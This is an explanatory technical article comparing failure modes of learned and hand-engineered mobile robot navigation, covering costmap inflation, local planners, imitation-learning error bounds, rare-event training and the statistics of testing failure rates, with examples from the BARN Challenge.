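# Rare failures in learned and hand-engineered robot navigation

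## Two ways to build a navigation system, and what counts as a rare failure

Robot navigation is the task of getting a mobile robot to a goal without hitting anything. Warehouse carriers, delivery robots and robot vacuum cleaners do it every day. Engineers build the software in two broad ways. In a hand-built system, also called a classical one, people write the rules, the models of the robot and the cost functions that decide where it drives. In a learned system, a function with many adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, turns sensor readings into motion, and training sets those numbers. Both work most of the time, and both fail in odd situations, such as a glass door, a very narrow gap, or a chair in a corridor that was empty yesterday. Comparing how badly they fail requires being clear about what each one computes and what counts as a failure.

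### One gap, two computations

Suppose a round robot 40 cm across faces two boxes 46 cm apart. Its lidar, a laser scanner, returns a distance for each direction in a wide arc ahead. These numbers are invented, but *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes similar physical courses. They were built from about 200 cardboard boxes for a robot contest called the BARN Challenge, with a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. The route through was obvious but difficult to drive.

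A hand-built stack first turns the scan into a costmap. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, the introductory guide to an open-source navigation package, describes this as a flat grid whose cells are free, occupied, unknown or "inflated". Inflation is how the software accounts for the robot's size. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, every cell closer to an obstacle than the robot's inscribed radius (the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline) gets a cost that marks a collision, and beyond that the cost decays exponentially. The source code of ROS, the Robot Operating System framework for which developers wrote much of this software, computes the decay as

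$$\text{cost}(d) = C\,e^{-k(d-r)} \quad \text{for } d > r,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $r$ the inscribed radius, $C$ the highest cost short of certain collision and $k$ a scaling factor, 10 per metre by default. In the middle of the gap $d$ is 0.23 m and $r$ is 0.20 m, so the cost is $C e^{-0.3}$, about 74% of the maximum. The default inflation reaches 0.55 m from each box, so no cell in the gap is free of cost. The strip in which the robot's centre may pass is 6 cm wide, barely more than one cell on a 5 cm grid. If an engineer pads the robot's outline by 4 cm, which sounds prudent, the strip vanishes and the gap becomes a wall.

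The global planner then searches the grid for the route to the goal with the lowest total penalty, typically with Dijkstra's algorithm or its faster variant A\*, weighing the high-penalty gap against any detour. Designers also have to decide how to treat cells the sensors have not covered. ROS's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* leaves the meaning of "unknown" to the user. Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2019), in *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments*, treated such cells as passable and replanned whenever the map changed. This optimistic choice can send a robot into a dead end, and the robot must then replan to get out.

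Given a route, the local planner (Nav2 calls it the controller) chooses the next motion, many times over during a trip. Four methods recur in this literature:

- The dynamic window approach, from 1997, considers only the forward speeds and turn rates that the robot can reach in the next fraction of a second. It projects each pair forward as a short arc, discards arcs that leave no room to stop before an obstacle, and picks among the rest by heading, clearance and speed.
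- The timed elastic band takes a piece of the global route, attaches times to its points and bends it by numerical optimisation. Clearance, speed and acceleration limits enter as weighted penalties, so a path that runs slightly too close to a box can still win if it is quick enough.
- The vector field histogram sorts the lidar points by direction, looks for runs of open directions ("valleys") and steers into one of them.
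- Model predictive control uses a model of the robot's motion to find the cheapest sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first and solves the problem again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, their report on the 2026 contest, describe a finalist that planned two seconds ahead in twenty steps.

When the robot can't find an acceptable motion, it runs recovery behaviours. The ones in the Nav2 guide are simple: the robot clears false obstacles from the costmap, backs up, spins in place and, if none of these work, messages an operator.

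Much of what happens at the gap therefore depends on a few numbers that somebody chose. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, reports that a University of Virginia team in the 2025 contest found the radius by which it enlarged obstacles to be among its most critical settings. The robot risked a collision if the radius was too small and deadlocked if it was too large.

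A learned policy uses the same scan differently. Temple University's entry in 2022, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, stacked the last ten scans (half a second) into an 80 × 80 grid, added a nearby point on the route, and fed both to a network that produced steering commands. The team assigned no costs to the cells and wrote no rule about clearance. How such a network behaves at a 46 cm gap depends on the gaps it met in training and on what the training rewarded. The network also has no separate setting for the robot's width, whereas Nav2 users can change that setting while the robot runs. This mattered because the Temple team had trained its policy on a smaller robot, in a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians, and moved it to the contest's larger robot without retraining. The team capped the speed near obstacles at 0.5 m/s, the smaller robot's maximum, but had no equivalent setting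 for the extra width.

### Where a learned policy comes from

Behaviour cloning is the simpler of the two main training methods. An expert, either a person or an existing planner, drives the robot while a computer records sensor readings and commands, and training adjusts the network until its commands match the recorded ones. The recordings cover only the places the expert went, so a small mistake can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar and lead to further mistakes, which is called compounding error.

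Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The policy drives, mostly in simulation, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. People still write the reward by hand. Temple's reward had terms for progress towards the goal, avoiding static objects, smoothness and staying clear of pedestrians' future paths. The method also needs a lot of driving. Mishkin and colleagues trained their agent for 5 million steps, equal to 5.8 days of continuous motion, and noted that some systems of the time used up to a billion steps, or years of motion. Few laboratories can run a real robot for that long, so the policy usually has to work despite the sim-to-real gap, the change in performance between a simulator and a physical machine.

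A modular system splits the job into parts, each of which can be hand-engineered or learned. The classical pipeline that Mishkin and colleagues built had parts for mapping, localisation (working out where the robot is), planning and locomotion. In one variant they changed only the depth input, replacing the sensor's measurements with depths that a neural network estimated from a single colour image. An end-to-end policy, by contrast, turns sensor readings into motion commands with no hand-built planner in between.

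The two labels mark the ends of a range, and people apply them loosely. The contest organisers supplied an "end-to-end" baseline in 2022, but it ran beneath a hand-built Dijkstra planner, as did Temple's policy. Another of the organisers' baselines used reinforcement learning only to adjust the parameters of the dynamic window approach.

Fuzzy control is close to the hand-built end. A fuzzy controller uses rules such as "if the obstacle ahead is near, go slowly", where "near" is a graded curve instead of a cut-off. *Fuzzy Logic Controller Design for Mobile Robot Outdoor Navigation* (2024) describes fuzzy control as handling a poorly defined system the way a human operator would. The controller averages the conclusions of several rules into an intermediate action. The paper's simulated controller reached the goal among obstacles, but designing it took trial and error, and the paper proposes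 using genetic algorithms or neural networks to tune the curves and rules. The 2025 contest winner, from Michigan Technological University, tuned its controller systematically. The team used statistical experiments to choose the number, type and range of the curves, then fitted their shape and position to data, with another trajectory planner as the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues still class it as a classical approach without any learning.

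It seems right to call a tuned controller hand-engineered, because people wrote its structure and an engineer can read its code to find out why the robot slowed down. But like a learned system, it can suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was tuned on and those it meets in use. For example, parameters that suit dense obstacle fields may suit a curving hallway badly.

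### Kinds of failure and the failure tail

A navigation attempt can go wrong in at least five ways, and published success rates often lump them together.

Collision is the most obvious failure, and it ranges from brushing a box to knocking it over. Getting stuck is less dramatic but very common. In the 2022 contest, Xiao and colleagues watched robots detect an imminent collision, rotate, back up, resume and detect the same collision again. The robots sometimes crashed, sometimes repeated this loop indefinitely, and occasionally got through. A timeout means the robot was still moving when its time ran out. Mishkin and colleagues allowed 50 seconds per episode, so a run that needed longer to reach the goal counted as a failure.

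A robot starts to drift off route when its estimate of its own position is wrong. Fast turns corrupt the estimate, and a previously valid plan then leads into an obstacle. Reaching the wrong goal is the hardest failure to notice, because the robot stops and reports success. This failure could hardly occur in Mishkin and colleagues' experiments, because their agents ended an episode when the distance to the goal fell below a threshold, and the simulator supplied the true distance. A real robot lacks this protection if it relies on a drifting position estimate or must find "the kitchen" by recognising it.

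These categories overlap. Drift can get a robot stuck, and the robot can then hit something while trying to free itself. A useful record therefore includes the first thing that went wrong as well as the final outcome.

Rarity, for its part, depends on where the robot works. If situation $i$ turns up on a share $p_i$ of trips and the robot fails in it with probability $f_i$, then, counting at most one such situation per trip, the overall failure rate is

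$$F = \sum_i p_i f_i .$$

A failure can be rare because the situation that causes it is rare. A robot may fail at tight gaps nine times in ten, but in an office where it meets one once a year, this hardly affects its overall failure rate. On a contest course made of tight gaps, the same weakness largely determines its results. A failure can also be rare because the robot very occasionally fails in a common situation, such as going through an ordinary doorway that it passes all day.

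The failure tail is the many small terms in that sum. Suppose 200 different oddities each turn up once in 10,000 trips and each ends the trip. Together they stop the robot on about 2% of trips, which is poor for a machine that makes dozens of trips a day. Fixing any one of them lowers the rate only from 2.00% to 1.99%, a change too small for an ordinary test to detect. Even if an engineer fixed ten of them, 95% of the failures would remain.

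### Graceful degradation

No designer will fix all 200, so it matters how a system behaves when it encounters one. Engineers call it graceful degradation when performance falls slowly as conditions worsen and the failures are mild, signalled and recoverable. This is too vague to test as a single property, but it can be split into four questions that can be answered separately with evidence.

1. How steeply does success fall as difficulty rises? Answering this takes a graded set of tests, such as the contest's 300 simulated courses, which run from fairly open ground to minimal clearance. Two systems with the same average can have very different curves.

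2. How severe are the failures? Most of the Temple robot's collisions in 2022 were light grazes along its side. A robot that hits boxes head-on at 2 m/s could have the same success rate.

3. Does the system signal trouble? The localisation software in Mishkin and colleagues' classical pipeline puts out an explicit failure flag when it loses track of its position. A plain learned policy produces a steering command for any input, familiar or not, unless its designers add a warning. Hand-built systems have silent failures too, for instance when the width in the configuration file is wrong.

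4. Can the system or its operator recover? Backing out of a dead end counts, and so does a person freeing the robot remotely. There is a slower kind of recovery as well, in which an engineer finds the cause and repairs it before the next trip.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same system, and building it by hand does not guarantee a good answer to any of them. The original version of the fuzzy controller that won in 2025 could not issue a stop or reverse command, even when a collision was imminent. The team had to add a separate safeguard that overrode the fuzzy rules, stopped the robot and backed it away.

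### Why the metric can decide the comparison

A robot that stops safely in front of the gap has still failed to make its delivery. In 2022 the organisers ran the dynamic window approach on the physical courses. They found it relatively safe compared with the finalists' systems, but it got stuck in narrow places very often. Whether it is better than a system that gets through more often but hits more boxes depends on how much a crash costs compared with a rescue. Suppose one robot completes 90 trips in 100 and stops safely on the other ten, while another completes 95 and crashes on five. The second has the higher success rate, but the first is the better choice if a crash costs more than twice as much as a rescue.

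The contest's simulation score gives a stop and a crash the same zero. In its later form, which Xiao and colleagues set out for 2026, the score for a course is

$$s = \mathbf{1}_{\text{success}} \times \frac{OT}{\text{clip}(AT,\, 2\,OT,\, 8\,OT)},$$

where $AT$ is the time taken, $OT$ is the time the shortest path would take at top speed, and the clip function holds $AT$ between the two limits. Any success earns between 0.125 and 0.5. A cautious system that finishes every course in four times the optimal time averages 0.25. A reckless one that crashes on three courses in ten and finishes the rest in twice the optimal time averages 0.35 and ranks higher. Count successes alone and the order reverses. Mishkin and colleagues' main measure, success weighted by path length, carries a different preference: it multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path the robot took, so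 a robot loses marks for a detour around a gap it could not safely pass.

Even the definition of a collision can change a result. For the physical runs in 2025, the organisers decided that only a "hard" collision, one that shifted a box, would count as a failure. The winning team completed all five of its runs on the first course, but in two of them the robot touched boxes without moving them. Under the 2022 rule, which allowed no contact, only three of the five runs would have counted as successes.

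## Why theory expects the two to fail differently

A hand-built system tends to fail when one of its designers' assumptions is false, for instance that the laser detects every obstacle. A learned policy tends to fail in situations that its training covered thinly or not at all. Most claims about which degrades more gracefully rest on these two mechanisms, and both are simple enough to work through with numbers.

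### Failure by violated assumption

A planner that looks only a short way ahead treats a move towards the goal as progress. If the goal is behind a U-shaped wall, the planner drives the robot into the pocket. Every small move back out increases the distance to the goal, so the robot stays there, in what engineers call a local minimum. The fuzzy controller that won the 2025 BARN Challenge had this weakness at first. According to Xiao and colleagues, its designers added a version of A\* search that simulates paths beyond the sensor's range, so the robot can follow a heading that initially leads away from the goal.

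Search helps only if the map is right. On the second physical course that year, robots could take several paths through a dense patch of boxes. Robots on one path saw that a side passage was a dead end, but robots on another never saw the boxes that closed it, so it stayed open on their maps. When a narrow passage later triggered replanning, the planner chose the dead end, and the robot got stuck while turning round to go there. The planner worked as intended, but it treated unseen space as free.

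Glass violates the assumption that a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface. A clean pane lets most of the beam through and can reflect the rest away from the scanner, which then often measures the distance to whatever is behind the pane. The costmap shows free space, and the robot drives toward the glass at normal speed. A larger inflation radius doesn't help, because the map contains no obstacle to inflate. Recovery behaviours don't start either, because the software has detected no problem. A sonar or a bumper would detect the glass, but only if an engineer had anticipated glass and equipped the robot for it.

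Sparse sampling causes the opposite error, making the robot miss a real gap. In the earlier example, the centre of the 40 cm robot has to pass through a strip 6 cm wide to clear the 46 cm gap. From 2 m away, that strip spans 1.7 degrees. A planner that tests straight headings every 5 degrees has about a one in three chance of testing one inside the strip, and is certain to do so only within 70 cm. Thinning the laser scan has a similar effect. With one beam every 5 degrees, neighbouring beams are 17 cm apart at 2 m, and if two of them pass through, the opening could be anywhere from 17 to 52 cm wide. Xiao and colleagues suggested that sensor noise and sparse sampling in the planning algorithm, rather than in the laser itself, had made narrow gaps hard to perceive for the 2025 entry from Ewha Womans University, which completed a single timed run.

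Planners based on numerical optimisation can also fail to find a trajectory. The solver looks for one that satisfies every constraint, and it may stop without one because none exists, because it started from a poor guess, or because it ran out of time. The University of Virginia team's optimiser failed frequently when it planned too far ahead, so the team cut the global route at a fixed distance and planned only to that point. This made the robot depend on the global route for everything beyond it. Failing to find a trajectory is one of the milder failures, because the solver normally reports it and the robot can stop.

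### Why no single inflation radius suits every passage

The Virginia team's other difficulty was how much to enlarge obstacles on the map. Let $r$ be the robot's radius, $m$ the extra padding, $w$ the width of a gap and $s$ the furthest the robot strays from its planned path because of position error, sensor noise and imperfect steering. The planner may choose any path that keeps the robot's centre at least $r + m$ from obstacles. To rule out contact, the padding must cover the straying, so $m \ge s$. For a path through the gap to exist at all, $w$ must exceed $2(r+m)$. Together these give

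$$s \;\le\; m \;<\; \frac{w}{2} - r .$$

With invented but plausible values for $s$, a robot of radius 20 cm faces the following choices.

| Passage | Robot strays by up to | Padding that works |
|---|---|---|
| 46 cm gap, slowly | 2 cm | 2 to 3 cm |
| 46 cm gap, at full speed | 5 cm | none |
| Corner in a 120 cm corridor, at full speed | 7 cm | 7 to 40 cm |

No single padding value works for both the slow gap and the fast corner. With 2.5 cm of padding, the robot gets through the gap but can clip the corner. With 7 cm, it clears the corner but treats the gap as closed, and deadlocks in front of an opening it could have driven through. On a grid with 5 cm cells, rounding alone can use up the 1 cm of freedom that the gap allows. The Virginia robot did clip corners, which the team blamed on insufficient tuning of the padding in its local costmap.

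The robot can slow down near obstacles, which reduces $s$. A cost that decays with distance, like the one in Nav2, pulls the path towards the middle of a gap without forbidding the edges, but someone has to choose how strongly it pulls. The software can also vary the padding from place to place, but it then needs a rule for when to do so. Each remedy adds a setting or an assumption. This probably explains part of the results on the first course in 2025, where the rules did not allow teams to retune between runs and three of the four teams failed every run. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the field needs planners that barely depend on such settings for their performance or that tune themselves.

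### How copying errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classic account of compounding error in behaviour cloning. Ordinary machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, but a cloned policy's steering determines what the robot sees next.

Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step along the expert's path, and a trip has $T$ steps. Each step on which the robot is wrong or lost costs 1. Assume, pessimistically, that the robot never finds its way back after its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a 2020 paper of that title, gives a short derivation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected cost is

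$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2 .$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the robot has more chances to make a mistake on a longer trip, and the other because each mistake affects more of the trip.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$ (20 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is 40 lost steps, and the exact sum is 18.8. If the robot could instead correct every mistake at the next step, the expected loss would be $\varepsilon T$, or 0.2 steps. About 18% of trips contain a mistake in either case, but those trips lose an average of 104 steps if the robot stays lost and little more than one if it recovers. Graceful degradation in a cloned policy therefore depends heavily on the ability to recover.

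The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ stops being informative on long trips. The total loss over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$, so the bound rules nothing out once $\varepsilon T$ reaches 1. With one error per thousand steps, that happens at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. For a ten-minute delivery, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 6,000 for the bound to be informative.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with ordinary cloning. The learned policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger retrains the policy on all the data collected so far and repeats the cycle, so the data gradually come to include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to. With enough rounds,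 the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to recover, $u$ is 5 and the extra cost in the example is about 1 step instead of 18.8.

This comparison flatters DAgger a little. Its $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in states that the policy itself visits, which are usually harder than the expert's, so the same value takes more work to achieve. Recovery also has to be possible. If one wrong turn sends the robot down a staircase, $u$ is close to $T$ and the quadratic bound returns. Somebody must also label all those states. A hand-built planner can do this cheaply where it works well, and Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner as the expert for one of their test problems, the game *Super Mario Bros.*

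These results apply to imitation learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation visits the states its own mistakes lead to during training, so its failures are more likely to come from differences between the simulator and the real world.

### When long trips carry no penalty, and when they carry a worse one

Part of the quadratic penalty comes from counting errors step by step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, counted whole trips instead. If a policy and a consistent expert start from the same place under the same conditions, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The policy is therefore as likely to depart from the expert during its own run as it is to disagree with the expert somewhere along a run the expert drives. We can estimate this probability directly from recorded demonstrations. If reaching the goal is worth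 1 and everything else 0, the policy's success rate can be lower than the expert's by at most this probability, which is 18 percentage points in the example, with no second factor of $T$.

They then analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's recorded actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

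$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward for a trip, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrated trips. With $R = 1$, a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most one percentage point. The same number suffices whether a trip takes 200 steps or 2,000.

This depends on three conditions. One of the candidates must match the expert exactly. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, which nearly all practical networks do. The expert must also always act the same way in the same state, which people don't. A driver may pass a pillar on the left today and on the right tomorrow. With a variable expert, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and if the robot earns reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square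 of the trip length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not make the clone worse relative to its expert. They acknowledged that their theory may miss practical complications, such as a set of candidates that doesn't contain the expert.

A more serious complication for robots is that a network will practically never exactly reproduce a steering command such as 0.137 radians per second. If any difference counts as a disagreement, the policy errs at every step, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bounds above are useless. The robot's performance then depends on whether small deviations grow or die out. A deviation of 1 mm that grows by 5% a step reaches 17 m after 200 steps, whereas one that decreases by 5% a step shrinks to almost nothing.

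Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even when the system damps disturbances by itself and the expert acts smoothly and consistently. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise one system and destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner faces. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate the expert will therefore go wrong on one of the two systems.

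This is a worst case and doesn't predict how every wheeled robot will behave. There are also known ways to avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system they had designed to be hard. Plain cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Sending no commands at all still ended up beating every learned policy. They also proved that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path. This seems achievable for a slow ground robot, since an expert can deliberately start from bad positions and record the way back. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that only observes the expert can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

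In theory, a cloned policy may not degrade with distance at all, or it may degrade quadratically or exponentially, depending on the conditions. A laboratory can directly test whether the robot returns to its path after a small push.

### The curse of rarity

A policy that recovers well from small errors can still fail in unusual situations, which its training data may rarely include. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this scarcity gets worse as the policy improves. They write about road vehicles, but the same arithmetic applies to robot navigation.

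Training adjusts a network's parameters along a gradient, which is the direction that would improve performance, averaged over examples. Suppose only failures carry useful information, they occur on a share $p$ of trips, and they all point in the same direction. With $n$ random trips, the relative error of the estimated gradient is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. At a failure rate of 10%, a thousand trips contain about 100 failures and the error is 9%. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand trips contain about one failure and the error is 100%, so the estimate is mostly noise. Collecting 100 failures at that rate takes about 100,000 trips.

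In practice, ordinary trips also add noise. Liu and Feng prove that a gradient estimated from all the data has at least $1/p$ times the variance of one that uses only the rare events, provided that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that gradients are about as large in ordinary events as in rare ones. They say they chose these idealised conditions mainly to keep the analysis clean. They also report that ordinary examples in safety-critical road perception often outnumber the important ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle less than a thousand to one.

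Developers can search for failures, for example with importance sampling in a simulator, but training on what they find can make a system less accurate on ordinary cases. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, using a small classification problem with one general rule and ten exceptional regions. They trained the same network on two sets of 110 examples, each with 10 exceptional and 100 ordinary examples. The first set covered one exceptional region and ten ordinary ones, and the second covered all ten exceptional regions and one ordinary one. The network trained on the second set was more accurate on the nine exceptional regions missing from the first (77.2% versus 45.4%) but less accurate on ordinary cases (70.8% versus 92.4%).

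That is a toy problem, designed to make the trade-off stark. For robots, He and colleagues kept the original policy, trained a specialist on risky situations and used a risk score to choose between them. The combined systems had 59–67% fewer failures than their baselines in locomotion and manipulation, but only 8–25% fewer on benchmarks for policies that follow language instructions. The curse of rarity therefore looks more like a reason random data collection stalls than a fixed limit on what learning can do.

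Engineers of hand-built systems also see few rare failures, but one good record can be enough for them to fix a problem. After a single crash into a glass door, an engineer can add a sonar check that applies to most glass doors, while one example among 100,000 will barely change a network. However, somebody has to diagnose and repair each kind of failure, and the earlier example of 200 oddities shows how slowly that reduces the total. A learned policy may cope with some of the 200 without having met them, because they resemble things in its training data, though the theory gives no estimate of how many.

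### Features that hold only in the training data

Training favours any signal that predicts the right action, even if the connection doesn't hold elsewhere. If every glass door in the training buildings has a red sticker, a policy can learn to stop for the stickers rather than the glass. It will do well in those buildings, including in tests, but will drive into glass doors that have no sticker.

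The signal can also be a quirk of the simulator. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) compared policies for a fast indoor robot. Two of the policies used the same 28 speed and turning commands but trained in different simulators. One simulator carried out commands instantly, while the other reproduced the real robot's delays and inertia. On the physical robot, the policy trained with instant responses succeeded in 10% of 20 trips, and the one trained with realistic motion succeeded in 92.5%, averaged over four rounds of 20 trips.

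The 10% is a rough figure because it comes from only 20 trips, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The simpler policy also did poorly when Janny and colleagues added realistic motion to the simulator, succeeding in 27.6% of 2,500 trips against 97.6% for the other policy. This makes the motion model a much more likely cause than the camera or the building. A hand-built controller with a wrong model of the robot's inertia would also perform worse, but its model is written down, so an engineer can measure the robot and correct the numbers.

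The mismatch in this example affected every trip, so a handful of real runs exposed it. But a false signal that fails in only one building in a thousand could go unnoticed for years.

### Do hand-built systems really fail more predictably?

The mechanisms above partly support the common view that hand-built systems fail in predictable ways and learned ones fail without warning. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the second claim in its abstract, which describes rare shifts in conditions as a major source of abrupt failure in learned driving and adds that most learned agents cannot estimate when their competence is insufficient. However, a failure that can be explained afterwards was not necessarily foreseeable, and explainable or foreseeable failures can still be abrupt or severe.

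The dynamic window approach shows how abruptly a hand-engineered system can fail. It permits only motions that leave the robot room to stop. A robot driving at 2 m/s, with a reaction delay of 0.1 s and braking at 2 m/s², needs 1.2 m to stop, so the planner lets it approach an obstacle to that distance at full speed. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.2 m and hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. The software gives no warning before braking starts. An engineer can easily explain the crash afterward, and could have foreseen it by asking about wet floors.

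Formal guarantees have the same limit. A proof of collision avoidance has the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot will not collide", and it follows that

$$P(\text{collision}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}).$$

The proof establishes the inequality but not the probabilities on its right-hand side. If perception misses an obstacle on one trip in 2,000 and the braking model is wrong on one in 5,000, the guarantee allows up to 7 collisions in 10,000 trips. Establishing those two rates requires measuring rare events, which the proof seemed to make unnecessary. Liu and Feng likewise note that formal methods for road vehicles typically assume a model of the system with bounded errors, and that it is hard to verify that the bounds cover every rare event. The proof is still useful because it reduces an open-ended worry about collisions to a list of things to check. The same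 caution applies to safety layers that override a learned policy, because they can act only on the obstacle data and robot model they receive.

Even the rule "stop if in doubt" assumes that a stationary robot is safe. The Virginia team's robot stopped when it predicted a collision with a moving obstacle, but the team realised that the obstacle might keep going and hit it, so they added a manoeuvre that backs the robot away. Their detector also assumed that moving obstacles were round and kept a fairly steady speed. That was true of the contest's obstacles, which were robot vacuum cleaners with cylinders on top, but a person pushing a trolley meets neither condition.

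Learned policies can acquire behaviour that nobody specified. Janny and colleagues found that their policy had learned to predict its own motion and correct the prediction with sensor readings, much like a Kalman filter, which engineers normally write by hand. The policy also tolerated changes to the robot's dynamics well, but was sensitive to errors in odometry, the position estimate from wheel rotation. A policy trained on gaps of many widths does not need a separate padding value for each width.

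A small piece of evidence from the contest also counts against a simple ranking. In the 2025 qualifier, the organisers also tested the entries among moving obstacles, which most teams had not designed for. The entry with the best score on static courses, 0.488 out of a possible 0.5, scored zero on this test. Only two entries scored above 0.1: a classical planner from George Mason University at 0.104 and a learning-based one from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology at 0.113. Two entries are too few to show that the designs are equal, but both kinds clearly did worse outside the conditions they were built for.

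Engineers can list many of the conditions under which a hand-built system will fail, because they wrote the assumptions down or can find them in the code. For a learned policy, the corresponding condition is distance from the training data, which nobody can reliably measure in advance. This seems to make hand-built systems easier to diagnose and repair, but it doesn't follow that they fail less often or less severely.

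### Predictions that experiments can check

Several of these arguments predict results that could turn out to be wrong.

1. If an experimenter narrows a gap centimetre by centimetre, a hand-built planner with fixed padding should succeed steadily and then stop succeeding at a width close to $2(r+m)$. For a robot of radius 20 cm, that is 45 cm with 2.5 cm of padding and 50 cm with 5 cm. Most failures just below that width should be deadlocks. A learned policy should decline more gradually and touch the sides more often, and the point where it declines should depend on the gaps in its training data.

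2. If a cloned policy can't recover, its losses should grow faster than the length of the trip. In the worked example, doubling the trip from 200 to 400 steps raises the expected loss from 18.8 to 70.5 steps, almost four times as much. With quick recovery it should only double. Pushing the robot a few centimetres off its path should separate the two cases sooner than a long trial would. DAgger, or demonstrations from bad starting positions, should narrow the difference.

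3. On unfamiliar courses, a hand-built system should lose more performance without retuning than with it. A policy trained on a wide variety of courses should need less adjustment, provided that the new courses resemble some of the old ones. Cold trials test this directly.

4. Changing a feature that a planner doesn't use, such as the colour of the walls for a lidar system, should leave it unaffected, while a camera-based policy may get much worse. Tests of end-to-end policies in real homes change many such features at once. Glass, slippery floors and a wrongly entered robot width should produce sharp failures in hand-built systems as well.

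5. As a policy improves, each extra thousand random trips should remove fewer failures. Data that concentrate on failures should restore some of the progress, and the experimenter should check whether performance on ordinary trips has fallen.

6. After a failure with a clear cause, changing one rule in a hand-built system should prevent most failures of that kind. Retraining a policy on the same single incident should help less and may change its behaviour elsewhere. If a policy could generalise reliably from one incident, hand-built systems would lose much of their advantage in repair.

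## What a given number of trials can show about rare failures

Most of these predictions are about failure rates, which testers can only estimate from a limited number of runs. The usual starting point is the binomial model. It assumes that every run fails with the same probability $p$ and that no run affects another, so the chance of exactly $k$ failures in $n$ runs is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

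Under this model, a robot that fails on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a failure.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose all $n$ runs succeed. A failure rate of $p$ would produce this result with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 runs without a failure, and nearly 1% after 300. The table gives the exact numbers of runs and assumes five minutes per run.

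| To show the failure rate is below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Time for the clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 104 days |

These are minimum numbers of runs, and a robot that is better than the target can easily fail during them. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing every run without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its failure rate must be about one-thirteenth of the target.

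Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. With plain random testing, estimating a failure probability of about $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error takes $10^{r+2}$ samples, a standard figure given by Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is a million runs.

### Seven successes in nine

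When $k$ runs fail, the upper limit of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have that chance.

The winner of the 2026 BARN Challenge had an official record of 7 successes in 9 runs. The exact 95% interval for its success rate is 40% to 97%, so its failure rate could be from 3% to 60%. The official record overstates the success rate because the organisers counted only the fastest three runs on each course. The full results published by Xiao and colleagues list 18 runs per team, including cold trials, and the winner and the runner-up each succeeded in 7. For 7 successes in 18 runs, the interval for the success rate is 17% to 64%.

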